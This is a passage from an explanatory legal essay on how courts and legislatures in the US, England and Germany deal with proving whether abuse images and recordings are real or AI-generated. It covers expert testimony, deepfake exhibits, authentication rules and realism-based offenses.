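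Judge Jeffrey Howard agreed that the conviction could not stand but objected to the new rule. The images were almost a decade old or older, and he thought the court should consider what technology could do when they were made. The First Circuit withdrew Torruella's opinion less than six months later. The replacement opinion still set aside Hilton's conviction, but on the narrower ground that the judge who convicted him had applied a definition that did not require a real child and so had not found every element of the crime.

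The First Circuit returned to the question in *United States v. Rodriguez-Pacheco* (2007). Rodriguez-Pacheco had pleaded guilty to possessing at least one illegal image, but he denied having ten, the number that would raise his recommended sentence. An FBI expert testified that several images showed real people, but the prosecutor did not ask him about one that the government needed to reach ten, apparently because she thought she already had. The trial judge studied that image, applied the criteria the expert had described and found that the child was real.

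Two of the three appeals judges upheld the sentence. At sentencing the government only had to show that the child was more likely real than not, but the majority said that the government does not need an expert to prove this at trial either. It relied on a 1987 decision holding that prosecutors do not have to "rule out every conceivable way the pictures could have been made." The accused could call his own expert to raise a doubt. The majority also saw little reason for doubt in this case, because database searches had matched several of the images to known victims, some had appeared in magazines in the 1970s or 1980s, and Rodriguez-Pacheco had admitted that one showed a real child. Torruella dissented, arguing that the trial judge was not qualified to tell a real child from a synthetic one by looking. Duhaime's *Expert testimony not required to distinguish pornographic images* explains that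 the First Circuit took the same position on experts in *United States v. Wilder* (2008).

### Expert opinion in *United States v. Frabizio*

In Rudy Frabizio's case, Judge Nancy Gertner asked whether anyone could tell by looking at an image that the person in it was real. Frabizio was charged with possessing 19 images. The government said three showed known victims, but Gertner had excluded those on other grounds. For the other 16, prosecutors told her they would have "to rely on the testimony of experts".

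The government's first expert was Hany Farid, a computer scientist whose software looked for statistical differences between photographs and computer-generated images. The defense pointed out that the program had labeled 30% of genuine photographs as computer-generated and a picture of a cartoon dragon as real. The government withdrew him after one day of the hearing.

It then offered Thomas Musheno, the FBI examiner who had described the database searches. He had concluded that six of the sixteen images definitely showed real children and that the other ten appeared to. He looked at each picture and filled in a checklist. He checked for 17 kinds of inconsistency, such as in shadows or perspective, and then considered whether the person looked human. There was no rule for how many items on the list made an image real.

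Federal judges must exclude expert testimony based on an unreliable method. Gertner asked Musheno several times whether anyone had ever tested his accuracy on a mixture of real and synthetic images. He answered, "I've never been tested." A colleague had checked his work, but only after seeing his conclusions, and no reviewer had ever disagreed with him. Musheno also accepted that people could alter an image without leaving a visible trace, so he declared pictures real only when he had several detailed ones to compare. Gertner answered that this assumed a forger would start from a single photograph. She also noted that Musheno was looking for signs of tampering, which a wholly synthetic image might not contain.

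In August 2006 the judge excluded the photography expert's testimony. She found that neither jurors nor a photography expert could tell by eye whether these images were real "to the level of certainty required in a criminal prosecution." The government would need a computer expert or evidence from outside the pictures.

Prosecutors asked Judge Gertner to reconsider, arguing that every appeals court let juries decide for themselves whether images were real. In a second ruling that November, she held that whether people can see the difference between real and synthetic images is a question of fact, which might have "one answer in 2000 and another in 2020." She applied her ruling to a pediatrician as well, because the pediatrician had also relied on looking at the pictures. But she clarified that the government had to meet only the ordinary criminal standard, not prove with certainty that the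 images were real. It could do that by showing that the technology to fake the images did not exist when they were made.

*Frabizio* is one trial judge's ruling, and *Rodriguez-Pacheco* made clear three months later that prosecutors in the First Circuit have no general duty to call an expert. Still, Gertner's approach was better, because she treated jurors' ability to tell real images from synthetic ones as something that researchers could measure and that might change, while the appeals courts treated it as common sense. In recent tests, viewers did about as well as chance on images and clips from the best generators, roughly as she expected.

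### The claim that nobody could make such images

The appeals courts' confidence made more sense at the time because prosecutors could say that realistic synthetic abuse images did not exist. Kreston wrote that no wholly synthetic image "virtually indistinguishable from a real image" had ever appeared, and that experts who went looking had "come away empty-handed." Slocum points out that Congress had also changed its view, finding such images cheap and easy to make in 1996 but finding no evidence in 2003 that anyone was making them.

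Kreston also argued that realistic synthetic images took a great deal of money and time to make. The animated film *Final Fantasy* took 200 animators four years and cost $115 million, yet she thought no reasonable juror would mistake its characters for actors. She estimated that an artist choosing the color of each pixel by hand, at ten seconds per pixel, would need more than five years to make one still image. This was a poor estimate even then, since artists had software that did most of this work, and Gertner had seen examples from the defense that she found nearly indistinguishable from photographs. But Kreston's broader point was reasonable, because an offender had no reason to spend months on a synthetic picture when he could download a real one for free.

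The judge in *Marchand* considered the technology and skill needed to make realistic images when he decided whether the defendant knew the children were real. The majority in *Rodriguez-Pacheco* saw no reason to assume that the images before it were made with such advanced technology, and thought it common sense that many of the images in circulation showed real children.

Nobody can now claim that synthetic abuse images do not exist. The Seventh Circuit wrote in *Anderegg* that generated images can be "virtually indistinguishable" from images of real abuse. According to NAAG, reports to NCMEC linked to generative AI rose from about 4,700 in 2023 to 400,000 in 2025. Only a few of those reports clearly concern a synthetic image, but they are enough to show that such images exist.

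Without that claim, the appearance of an image proves very little to a juror, a photography examiner or a pediatrician. Quantity also proves less now that a generator can produce hundreds of images in an afternoon. Kreston had suggested that jurors would not believe that so many images were synthetic. Even an expert on how people make synthetic images, the kind of witness Gertner wanted, may no longer help the prosecution. In a 2012 New Hampshire case, prosecutors planned to call a witness on ["the process by which a virtual image or video might be made"]. Such a witness could have told jurors in 2004 that the process was hard, but would now have to say that it is easy.

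In that case, defense lawyers asked the U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire to exclude the testimony because the government had disclosed it late. Defense lawyers today might want to call such a witness themselves.

Evidence from outside the picture is more reliable. A witness who knows the child can still prove that the child exists, but recognizing the face no longer proves that somebody abused the child on camera, because offenders can now put a real child's face into a scene that never happened. A database match is strongest when investigators find the same picture and not only the same face, because no current generator could have made a photograph that police logged in 2010. Other reliable records of a picture's date can also show that it predates the generators, but anyone can change the date stored in a file. Dates will help in fewer cases as more of the pictures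 in circulation postdate the generators.

### Prosecutions since 2024

In recent cases, federal prosecutors have often avoided this problem by treating real and synthetic files as different offenses. In February 2026 an Ohio jury convicted Cody Prater on all four counts, according to the Justice Department's *Repeat sex offender convicted at trial of child pornography crimes*. Prosecutors presented videos of real children as child pornography, and images he had made from text prompts as obscenity. The department did not explain how prosecutors proved that the children in the videos were real.

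In June 2026, a jury in Springfield, Missouri, convicted Koppenhaver after deliberating for about 50 minutes. According to the Justice Department (2026), all the images charged as child pornography showed real children, while the obscene ones came from an AI website that he had used to depict female celebrities as minors. Data on the images showed where they came from. In Alaska, Anthaney O'Connor also had AI-generated images, but he pleaded guilty to receiving child pornography from another offender, according to the Justice Department's *Alaska Man Who Received Images of Child Pornography*.

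Prosecutors cannot easily sort files this way if the accused got them from a stranger.

Proof can also be easier when the AI image started from a photograph of a real child. In August 2026 a Georgia court convicted a man on 118 counts of sexual exploitation of children. He had stocked drink machines in schools, and officials said he had used AI to turn pictures of more than 150 minors into abuse material (Croft, 2026, *Man sentenced after using AI to make sexual images of minors*). He received a 40-year sentence.

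Hugh Nelson, a man from Bolton, made abuse images to order from ordinary photographs of children that his customers sent him. He used 3D modeling software with an AI face-transfer function to make figures that resembled the children. *Evolution of AI in child sexual abuse material* (Rackham, 2025), an article for the College of Policing, reports that most of the customers were fathers, uncles, family friends or neighbors of the victims. Greater Manchester Police identified Nelson by tracing his customers' payments. They then used his chat records to work out which photographs he had started from, which allowed them to find and protect the children.

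English law treats a realistic generated image much like a photograph, but Nelson's images looked like cartoons, which normally fall under a lesser offense of possessing "prohibited images." Police and prosecutors instead used a provision that covers a tracing or other image derived from a photograph. They agreed to charge an image as an indecent photograph if they could link it to a real picture, or if chats or other data showed that a real picture had existed, even if it was missing. The software's developers showed investigators how to tell from the code whether Nelson had used the face-transfer function.

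On this basis police classified 1,807 images that Nelson had made, and 119 that he had distributed, as indecent images of children. They classified another 1,391 as prohibited images because they could not trace a source photograph. Even with Nelson's devices, his messages and the developers' help, police could not connect about four in ten of the images to a real child. A lesser offense covered those images, so the case did not collapse.

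Nelson pleaded guilty to 16 charges, and in October 2024 a judge sentenced him to 18 years in prison and six more on extended licence, according to the Crown Prosecution Service's *Man who used AI technology to create child sexual abuse images jailed*. Three of the charges concerned messages in which he had encouraged others to rape children. The case is more useful as a guide to how police can investigate than as a legal precedent, because Nelson did not contest the charges at a trial and Crown Court decisions do not bind other courts. Rackham therefore overstates its legal force in calling it a landmark ruling that other forces can now rely on.

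### Claims that real abuse images are fake

No defendant in a reported abuse-image case from 2024 to 2026 appears to have won an acquittal by arguing that real material might be AI-generated. That argument does not seem to have decided any of the trials described above either. Justice Thomas made the same observation about computer-generated images in 2002, when the technology was far worse.

This is some evidence against the government's prediction, but weaker than it looks, because an acquittal usually produces no written opinion and a local one may get no press coverage. Many defendants also plead guilty. Prosecutors who can choose among hundreds of files will leave out the doubtful ones, and if every file is doubtful they may not bring the case. A serious problem of proof would probably show up first in those decisions, but nobody seems to publish a count of them.

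A wrongful conviction would be just as hard to detect, because nobody can show that the jury was wrong if nobody can identify the child. As far as published cases show, appeals court decisions still let juries decide from the images alone whether a child is real, so a jury could convict a man whose pictures show no actual child.

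## When courts could not tell whether a recording was authentic

Abuse-image cases are unusual because jurors often cannot convict unless they find that the picture shows a real person. In most trials, a recording's authenticity is not an element of the offense. A burglar filmed by a doorbell camera is guilty because he broke in, and prosecutors can prove that with his fingerprints if the video is unreliable. Judges still check recordings before jurors see them, but the standard is low, so jurors resolve most doubts about authenticity.

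### What the judge decides

*Authentication* means showing that a piece of evidence is what the party offering it says it is. Rule 901 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, which most states have copied or adapted, requires that party to produce evidence "sufficient to support a finding" that the item is genuine. The judge decides only whether a reasonable jury could conclude that the item is more likely genuine than not, and leaves the credibility of witnesses to the jury. The Supreme Court described this way of screening evidence in *Huddleston v. United States* (1988).

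The authentication rule is easy to satisfy. Someone who was there can testify that the video shows what happened, or the party offering the recording can point to distinctive details in it or show that a reliable system produced it.

Suppose a shopkeeper swears that a video shows the robbery of her shop, and the accused swears that AI made it. The judge will normally let the jury watch it. If a juror thinks the video is 60% likely to be genuine and nothing else places the accused in the shop, that juror must acquit. But if two customers recognized him and his fingerprints are on the till, the juror can convict without deciding whether the video is genuine, because the criminal standard of proof applies to each element of the offense, not to each piece of evidence.

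The rule dates from the 1970s, when faking a film took skill and money. Courts have already seen both fabricated evidence and genuine evidence that somebody calls fabricated, and *Deepfakes in Court*, an article on national security trials, warns that judges must now expect both.

### A fabricated witness in *Mendones v. Cushman & Wakefield*

Ariel and Maridol Mendones, who had no lawyer, sued the real estate company Cushman & Wakefield in Alameda County, California. They asked Judge Victoria Kolakowski to rule in their favor without a trial, and supported the request with videos, photographs and screenshots of messages, according to a summary by the law firm DDG. Two of the videos appeared to show a woman named Geri Haas giving evidence.

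Kolakowski became suspicious when she watched the videos. Haas's face showed no expression and the picture looped. Legal Futures' *The next frontier of AI in the courts* reports that Haas's mouth did not match the words, and that Kolakowski also noticed a monotone delivery, missing pauses and odd word choices. She could compare the videos with another exhibit that seemed to be a genuine recording of Haas. Extracts from her order published by EDRM, an organization for lawyers who handle electronic evidence, show that her suspicion grew at a hearing on June 12, 2025, when Maridol Mendones said that some of the witnesses in the suspect exhibits were dead or that she could not contact them.

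In July Judge Kolakowski ordered the plaintiffs to answer questions about the exhibits and to explain why she should not end the case. Maridol Mendones tried to blame Haas for one video. eDiscovery Today (2025) quotes Kolakowski's response, which relied on the file's metadata. The metadata listed an iPhone 6 Plus running iOS 12.5.5, but Apple's AI features need iOS 18 and an iPhone 15 Pro. Either the metadata was accurate and Haas could not have made the fake with Apple's software on that phone, or the file itself was unreliable.

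On September 9, 2025, Kolakowski dismissed the case permanently, a penalty known as a terminating sanction. She could have excluded the exhibits and let the claims continue, but she found that the plaintiffs had been "intentionally submitting false evidence" (quoted in University of Colorado Boulder, 2025). Exclusion alone would also be a weak deterrent, since a litigant who risks losing only the fake evidence has little reason not to submit it.

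The plaintiffs asked Kolakowski to reconsider, arguing that she had suspected fakery but had not proved it. She refused in November 2025. Their argument is weak against excluding the exhibits, because they had to show that the exhibits were genuine. It is stronger against the dismissal, which rested on a finding that they had used fakes deliberately. Kolakowski had several independent signs to support that finding (the face, the file data, the missing witnesses), and she had given the plaintiffs a chance to explain them. A judge in a civil case can usually find facts on the balance of probabilities. If prosecutors had charged the couple with fabricating evidence, they would have had to use the same signs to prove the charge to a jury beyond reasonable doubt, including which of the two knew the exhibits were fake.

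The videos were also poorly made, and a clip from one of the best generators might not make a judge suspicious. The file data and the missing witnesses could still raise doubts, but only if somebody thought to ask about them.

### Genuine recordings that somebody calls fake

A party can also challenge a real recording as a possible deepfake, which requires no technology. In 2023, Tesla's lawyers, defending a suit over a fatal crash, declined to accept that recorded public statements by Elon Musk were authentic, because Musk is a frequent target of deepfakes. Judge Evette Pennypacker criticized this reasoning, saying it would let famous people say anything in public and later disown it.

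*State v. Amyda*, an Iowa prosecution, was harder because police could not trace the recording or find the device that made it. *Claiming deepfake was not enough to get video evidence suppressed* (Brown, 2026) explains that a woman received a video of someone sexually abusing her while she slept. She recognized her bedroom, her clothing, her own body and a distinctive tattoo on the defendant's hand. The defendant argued that the prosecution needed a witness who had seen the events or could explain how the recording was made. He also relied on the *best-evidence rule*, which lets a court refuse a copy if there is a genuine question about whether the original is authentic.

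The trial judge admitted the video, the jury convicted, and the Iowa Supreme Court affirmed. The court held that circumstances and distinctive details can authenticate a recording, and that the woman's testimony was enough for a jury to find the video genuine. The defendant's lawyer had cited well-known deepfakes but offered no evidence that anyone had manipulated this video, so there was no genuine question about the original's authenticity.

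The ruling is right about admission, because otherwise a lawyer could keep out any recording by observing that deepfakes exist. But the court expected evidence of manipulation from a defendant who had no device to examine, no file history to test, and possibly no money for an expert. A fabricator would usually find it easier to copy a tattoo than the inside of a private bedroom, so some of the details she recognized were much better evidence than others. Jurors could weigh that difference, but they may mistake the judge's decision to admit the video for a finding that it is genuine.

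Canadian judges have reached much the same position. *What the Canadian Judicial Council Says About AI and Deepfake Evidence* (Lee, 2026) summarizes the council's new guidance, which advises judges neither to accept a claim of fakery merely because the technology exists nor to dismiss it out of hand. The guidance cites *R. v. Medow*, a 2025 Ontario case about police body-camera footage. The judge agreed that deepfakes are real and improving, but rejected the claim of manipulation because nothing supported it. Such claims may not always seem so implausible. The University of Colorado Boulder points to a demonstration in which a Washington Post reporter used the video generator Sora 2 to make fake body-camera footage. Police footage usually has a custodian who can produce the original, but a clip that arrives on someone's phone often has none.

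### Proposals to change the federal rules

Changes to the federal evidence rules start with the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, a panel of judges, lawyers and academics. One of its two drafts on AI, Rule 901(c), is aimed at deepfakes. The committee had prepared this draft but not approved it when it met in May 2026, according to its agenda book (2026). The draft would shift the burden between the parties, according to Mondaq. The table compares it with the present rule.

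| What the party objecting to the recording does | Rule 901 now | With draft Rule 901(c) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Points out that deepfakes exist | The judge admits the recording if a jury could find it genuine | No change |
| Offers enough evidence for a jury to find that this recording is a deepfake | The same test applies, and the jury resolves the dispute | The party offering the recording must persuade the judge that it is more likely genuine than not |

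The draft would have made no difference in *Amyda*, where the defendant offered no evidence of fakery. In a case like *Mendones*, it would require the plaintiffs to convince the judge that the videos were probably genuine before a jury saw them. In criminal trials, the prosecution usually offers the recording, so the draft would mostly protect defendants. But the judge would still admit a recording she thought was 55% likely to be genuine.

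A harder question is what counts as enough evidence of a deepfake. The original recording would be enough, but the objecting party often doesn't have it. A result from a detection program is easier to get. The committee's other draft, Rule 707, would require machine-generated evidence offered without an expert witness to meet the reliability standard that Rule 702 sets for experts. A detector's result offered on its own would presumably have to meet that standard too. Many should fail, because detectors do badly on generators they were not trained on.

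Rule 707 mainly concerns output that everybody knows a machine produced. *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)*, a law review article, explains that the committee wanted a stricter test for such output than the existing one for evidence from a process or system, with an exception for things like electric scales. Courts already hear disputes over openly AI-made material. The law firm Quinn Emanuel recounts that in *State v. Puloka* a court excluded an AI-enhanced video, partly because the risk of prejudice outweighed its value as evidence. Billeaud reports in *Sentence tossed in Arizona case where deceased victim was depicted speaking* that the sentence was thrown out in October 2026 because the victim's family had shown the court an AI-generated video of the dead man speaking. Nobody in the Arizona case mistook the video for a real recording, so authentication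 played no part in the result.

Neither rule was in force in early December 2026. The committee published Rule 707 for comment in 2025 and received more than 70 written comments. On May 7, 2026, it decided to gather more information instead of sending the rule forward. Lawyers for Civil Justice's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration* describes a symposium scheduled for October on whether either draft is needed. A draft the committee approves must still pass another judicial committee, the Judicial Conference, the Supreme Court and Congress.

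Opponents of Rule 707 object for different reasons. The American Bar Association calls it redundant, according to LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026). WLF argues in *In re Proposed Rule of Evidence 707* (2026) that the rule would let in more unreliable testimony because it sets terms on which machine output can reach a jury without an expert. The best argument for leaving Rule 901 alone is that the problem has hardly arisen. According to a witness statement in the hearing papers published by U.S. Courts (2026), the committee's reporter, the scholar who drafts its proposals, had found no reported case discussing an attempt to introduce a deepfake. *Mendones* is a state trial court's order, and even counting it, there are few such cases.

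Reformers answer that courts know only about the fakes that were detected. When the committee chose to wait in 2024, Law360's *Courts' 'Wait And See' On Deepfake Rule Gets Mixed Reviews* quoted Maura Grossman, a lawyer and computer science professor, who wanted judges to be able to keep a recording from jurors when there is credible evidence that it is a deepfake. Jurors may remember a vivid fake even after somebody exposes it. Rebecca Delfino, a law professor, proposed that judges rather than juries decide authenticity. In a criminal case, the judge's decision could not bind the jury where authenticity is itself an element of the offense, because the Constitution leaves every element to the jury. Judges are also not obviously better than jurors at spotting fakes.

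The present rule works well enough when there is evidence outside the recording. When there is none, draft Rule 901(c) would do little, because the objecting party could not trigger it. The draft rule would help mainly when someone has real but incomplete evidence that a recording is fake, and nobody knows how common those cases are.

Some states have acted on their own. Utah's evidence committee had its own drafts of Rules 707 and 901 by January 2025 (Utah Supreme Court Advisory Committee on the Rules of Evidence, 2025). Louisiana passed a law that year requiring lawyers to use reasonable diligence to check that their evidence is authentic. Such duties apply only to lawyers, so they would not have stopped the plaintiffs in *Mendones*, who represented themselves.

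### When prosecutors have to prove that a recording is fake

These rules all govern what a jury may see. They do not help a prosecutor whose charge requires her to prove that a recording is real, or that it is synthetic.

In March 2021, prosecutors in Bucks County, Pennsylvania, announced that Raffaela Spone had anonymously sent her daughter's cheerleading coaches fake images of the girl's rivals naked, drinking or smoking. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *A Bucks County woman created 'deepfake' videos to harass rivals* (2021) reported the accusation, and the story spread worldwide. By a hearing in May, prosecutors were backing away from the deepfake accusation, and Thalen's *Case against 'deepfake mom' falls apart after prosecutors backtrack* reported that they had admitted they could not prove it. The judge still sent the case to trial on three counts of cyber harassment of a child and one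 of harassment, because the prosecution now argued that Spone's messages themselves were meant to smear and frighten the girls.

A jury convicted Spone in March 2022 after about an hour and a half. The prosecution offered no evidence that anyone had altered the images, and the four-day trial made clear that nobody had, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *A Bucks cheerleading mom was found guilty of harassing her daughter's rivals* (2022). One genuine video showed a girl vaping. Spone received three years of probation, appealed, and sued the district attorney and others for defamation. Gizmodo reports that sworn statements from a cheerleader and a parent appear to support her allegation that officials knew the vaping video was real.

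The conviction survived because harassment does not require that the videos be fake. If Pennsylvania had charged her with making a deepfake, the charge would have failed, and rightly. If that offense had presumed that a disputed video was synthetic unless the accused proved otherwise, she might have had to show where real videos came from. The person in an embarrassing recording is the most natural witness to whether the events happened, but has a reason to deny them even if the recording is real.

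New Hampshire does make fakery an element of the offense. It is a felony there to knowingly create, distribute or present a deepfake likeness of an identifiable person for a purpose such as embarrassing or defaming them. New Hampshire General Court's *Fraudulent Use of Deepfakes* defines deepfakes to include recordings in which somebody has digitally altered a person's face, body or voice so that the person appears, for example, to say something they never said. Prosecutors must therefore prove the alteration beyond reasonable doubt. Defense lawyers might argue that a clip generated from scratch has not been "altered".

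The first defendant under this statute was Jaxen Cole, known on social media for motorcycle stunts. According to The Laconia Daily Sun, prosecutors said that he had posted a police officer's body-camera video with the officer's voice changed. A jury acquitted him in September 2026, as Martin reported in *Jury finds internet personality not guilty on felony deepfake charges*. Sandle (2026), in *New Hampshire deepfake acquittal highlights evidentiary gap*, connects the verdict to the difficulty of proving that content is AI-generated. The jury's reason is uncertain, but the dispute over Cole's purpose seems a likelier one. His lawyer had said before trial that the video was protected satire or parody, and the police had strong evidence of alteration because they could compare the post with the original footage. Without the original, prosecutors might have had only the officer's word that he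 never said those things.

Legislatures sometimes add an offense for synthetic recordings to an existing one for real recordings, hoping to close the gap, but the extra offense helps only when somebody can show which kind a recording is. Suppose somebody posts a phone call in which a mayor seems to admit taking a bribe. If the call is genuine, the poster may have broken the law on secret recording, and if it is fake, the law on deepfakes. The mayor denies saying it, as he would in either case, and there is no original to check. Jurors who think the call is 60% likely to be genuine must acquit on both charges, even if they are certain that the poster committed one of the two crimes. If somebody could show whether the call was genuine, prosecutors could usually prove the right charge.

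If a single offense covers a recording whether it is real or synthetic, the jury does not have to decide which it is. Federal jurors must agree on each element of an offense, but they generally need not agree on how the accused satisfied it. A single offense makes sense when real and synthetic recordings are wrong for the same reason, as when someone sends either kind to torment a teenager. It does not work when the law may punish only one kind. After *Osborne* and *Anderegg*, that is the case for abuse images kept at home, so a single offense does not help a prosecutor who cannot tell whether the child in such an image is real.

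## Offenses defined by how realistic an image looks

A legislature that wants one offense to cover both real and synthetic abuse images can define it by how the images look. Prosecutors then have to prove that an image looks like a photograph of a child, but not that the child exists. In many trials the evidence would barely change, because American juries have often inferred that a child was real from the picture alone. The definition matters when the defense can show that the image is synthetic, which defeats a charge that requires a real child but not one that requires only a realistic image.

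Laws of this kind are older than generative AI. The British Parliament passed one in 1994, the US Congress in 1996, and Germany in 1997. Congress rewrote its law in 2003.

### From "appears to be" to "indistinguishable"

In *Free Speech Coalition*, the Supreme Court struck down the part of the 1996 federal definition of child pornography that covered any image that "appears to be" of a minor. Congress replaced those words a year later in the PROTECT Act. The definition, in 18 U.S.C. § 2256 (*Definitions for chapter*), still includes images made with a real minor and altered images of an identifiable one. It also includes digital or computer-generated pictures of sexual conduct if the picture "is, or is indistinguishable from, that of a minor." A picture is indistinguishable if "an ordinary person viewing the depiction would conclude" that it shows an actual minor. This test excludes drawings,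 cartoons, sculptures and paintings, and a narrower definition of sexual conduct leaves out some simulated scenes.

The Senate Judiciary Committee's *The PROTECT Act of 2003* (2003) covers an earlier draft that placed the same test in a different paragraph. Under that draft, prosecutors would have to prove that the image has a link to interstate commerce, that it is digital, that an ordinary person would think the child is real, and that the conduct fits the narrower definition. The committee counted any image found on a computer as digital, so a scan of an old photograph would qualify.

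For the mental element, the committee wanted prosecutors to have to show that the accused knew the image was sexual and lifelike, but not that he believed the child was real. Shortly after *Free Speech Coalition*, a federal judge in New York had held in *United States v. Reilly* that the government must prove the defendant knew the images showed real children. The committee rejected that reading because a defendant's false claim that he thought an image was synthetic is "so easy to make, yet so difficult to disprove."

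Under section 2252A of the U.S. Code, a first offender who distributes or receives such an image faces between five and 20 years in prison. Possession carries up to ten years, or up to 20 if an image involved a child under 12. It is unclear how a jury would apply that age limit to a child who does not exist. The defendant can defeat most of these charges by proving that nobody used a real minor to make the image, so whether the image is real still matters, but Congress put the burden of proof on the defense.

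### Why Congress chose appearance

The Senate Judiciary Committee reported that prosecutors had already lost some cases because of *Free Speech Coalition*. A New Mexico defendant had been acquitted on one set of images, and judges in Maine and New York had let two other defendants withdraw guilty pleas. Prosecutors around the country had told NCMEC that they would drop pending cases unless it could identify the children, and many had dropped them. This is better evidence than the government gave the Supreme Court, where it could not point to a single acquittal. But it comes from the first ten months after the decision, when prosecutors were still working out how to prove that a child was real. The former prosecutor Slocum judged them very successful by 2004.

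The committee also relied on its finding that realistic synthetic images were so expensive to make that the overwhelming majority of abuse images showed actual children, and would continue to for the foreseeable future. If that is true, an appearance test makes few mistakes. If police seize 1,000 lifelike images, ten of them synthetic, the test relieves prosecutors of proving that the children in the other 990 are real, and it wrongly treats ten images as records of abuse.

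Three members of the committee, Patrick Leahy, Joseph Biden and Russell Feingold, supported the bill but thought this part was probably unconstitutional. They believed the Supreme Court had left Congress able to ban only images that are obscene or involve real children. The draft's new category did not require either. They noted that the phrase "virtually indistinguishable" came from Justice O'Connor's opinion, not the majority's.

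The senators preferred to ban only obscene images, and an expert witness, NCMEC, had told them in writing that most judges and juries would find 99 to 100% of child pornography obscene. The committee replied that obscenity laws had failed children before, in *Ferber*, where the jury acquitted the seller of every obscenity charge. Neither argument is strong, because NCMEC's figure was an estimate without data and *Ferber* was a single trial in the 1970s.

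No court has settled the dispute. Gray (2021), in *Do You Know It When You See It?*, a law review note on altered images, found that nobody had challenged the 2003 definition in federal court by October 2021, probably because prosecutors had not relied on it in a case that would test it. They can prosecute cases involving images of real children under the older definition, and they charge wholly synthetic images as obscenity, according to Thorn's *The ENFORCE Act* (2025), an explanation of the law by a child-safety nonprofit. If the government used the 2003 definition against a wholly synthetic image that was not obscene, a court would have to reconcile the charge with *Free Speech Coalition*.

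### Obscenity in place of realism

Congress also took the senators' preferred route in section 1466A of Title 18 of the U.S. Code, *Obscene visual representations of the sexual abuse of children*. Prosecutors charged this offense in *Anderegg*. It applies to pictures of any kind, including drawings and cartoons, whether or not they look realistic, and prosecutors do not have to prove that the minor exists. The main version of the offense instead requires the image to be obscene under the *Miller* test.

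Prosecutors can also use an alternative version, which covers an image that "is, or appears to be," of a minor engaged in one of a list of more extreme acts and that lacks serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value. The Senate Judiciary Committee described this as a class of "hardcore" material that is always obscene. However, jurors do not have to find the image patently offensive by community standards, as the full *Miller* test requires. This version also brings back the phrase "appears to be," which the Supreme Court had found too broad in 2002. Leahy, Biden and Feingold objected that defendants could not clear themselves by proving that the person shown was an adult, and the committee answered that this had never been a defense to obscenity.

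Courts have split over the alternative version. In *United States v. Handley* (2008), a prosecution over Japanese comics, a federal judge in Iowa struck it down because it did not require full proof of obscenity. The Eleventh Circuit rejected a similar challenge in *United States v. Dean* (2011). An appeals court upheld the main version in *Whorley* as applied to a man who received obscene cartoons, and the only clear limit on that version is the one *Anderegg* set for possession at home.

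Obscene images carry the same prison terms as child pornography. Prosecutors who know that an image is synthetic therefore lose little by charging obscenity, except that they must persuade jurors the image is obscene.

### How Britain, Germany and the Budapest Convention define realism

In England and Wales, the Protection of Children Act 1978 covers indecent photographs of children and indecent *pseudo-photographs*, a term Parliament added in 1994. A pseudo-photograph is an image that "appears to be a photograph," however it was made. If the image gives the impression that the person shown is a child, the court must treat it as showing a child, even if some physical features are an adult's. Prosecutors do not have to prove that the child exists or that anyone used a camera. The maximum sentence is ten years for making or distributing the image and five for possessing it.

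Prosecutors must still prove that the accused knowingly made the image. *AI-Generated Indecent Images and UK Criminal Law*, a guide by the defense law firm Reeds, points out that a user who typed a vague or non-sexual prompt may not have meant to create the resulting image. He still commits an offense if he then keeps the image knowing what it shows.

Images that do not look like photographs fall under a separate offense, possession of a prohibited image of a child, in the Coroners and Justice Act 2009. The image must be pornographic and grossly offensive, disgusting or otherwise obscene, and the maximum sentence is three years. According to Reeds, the sentencing guideline starts at 12 months in custody for one indecent photograph of the most serious category, while one prohibited image may lead to a community order and no entry on the sex offender register, so a judgment about how realistic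 an image looks can decide whether someone goes to prison.

English courts cannot strike down an Act of Parliament, and they have applied the pseudo-photograph rule for three decades. Peters (2026), in *AI‑Generated Indecent Images*, writes that they have shown little leniency to defendants who argue that no child was harmed. The two examples do not quite support this, because both defendants used photographs of real children. In *R v Jaycock*, the defendant had put children's faces into adult pornography, and the Court of Appeal upheld treating the images as newly produced. He was sentenced to three years and ten months. Neither his sentence nor Hugh Nelson's, in the other example, shows how a court would treat an image that depicts no real child.

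Section 184b of Germany's Criminal Code punishes possession of child pornography that reproduces an actual or "realistic" (*wirklichkeitsnah*) event, and it defines a child as someone under 14. The legislature added the word "realistic" in 1997 because it expected defendants to claim that their pictures were fictitious and prosecutors to be unable to disprove it. Since 2024, possession has carried between three months and five years in prison, and distribution between six months and ten years. Distributing obviously fictional material carries a lower sentencing range, and possessing it is not a crime. A separate offense of producing the material without planning to distribute it covers only actual events, but someone who generates a realistic image and keeps it is guilty of possession. No German court appears to have struck the rule down.

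The Budapest Convention on Cybercrime, a 2001 Council of Europe treaty that the United States has ratified, has a similar category. Article 9 requires countries to criminalize certain acts involving child pornography, which it defines to include "realistic images representing a minor" and images of "a person appearing to be a minor." Countries may opt out of covering either type of image and of criminalizing possession. The United States agreed to cover these two types only as far as its Constitution permits. The treaty sets no prison terms but requires penalties that can include imprisonment.

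The treaty's official commentary gives a different reason from Germany's. It says that although such images may not harm a real child in the picture, people may use them to draw children into abuse, and they support a subculture that favors it. This argument concerns the effects of synthetic images and does not depend on whether prosecutors can tell them from real ones.

| Law | What prosecutors must prove about the image | What they need not prove | Longest prison term for a first offense |
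| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US, "indistinguishable" images | It is digital, and an ordinary person would conclude that it shows an actual minor | That the minor exists, unless the defense proves otherwise | 20 years for distribution; 10 for possession, or 20 if the child is under 12 |
| US, obscene images (main version) | It depicts a minor and is obscene | That the minor exists or the image looks real | The same |
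| England and Wales, pseudo-photographs | It is indecent, looks like a photograph and gives the impression of a child | That the child exists | 10 years for making or distribution, 5 for possession |
| England and Wales, prohibited images | It is pornographic, obscene in character and shows a child, who may be imaginary | That the image looks real | 3 years |
| Germany, realistic depictions | It shows a realistic event involving a child under 14 | That the event happened | 10 years for distribution, 5 for possession |

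### The ENFORCE Act

The US Senate passed the *Enhancing Necessary Federal Offenses Regarding Child Exploitation Act* (ENFORCE Act) on December 16, 2025. Supporters present the bill, which is still before Congress, as an answer to AI-generated abuse images, but it would not change the "indistinguishable" definition.

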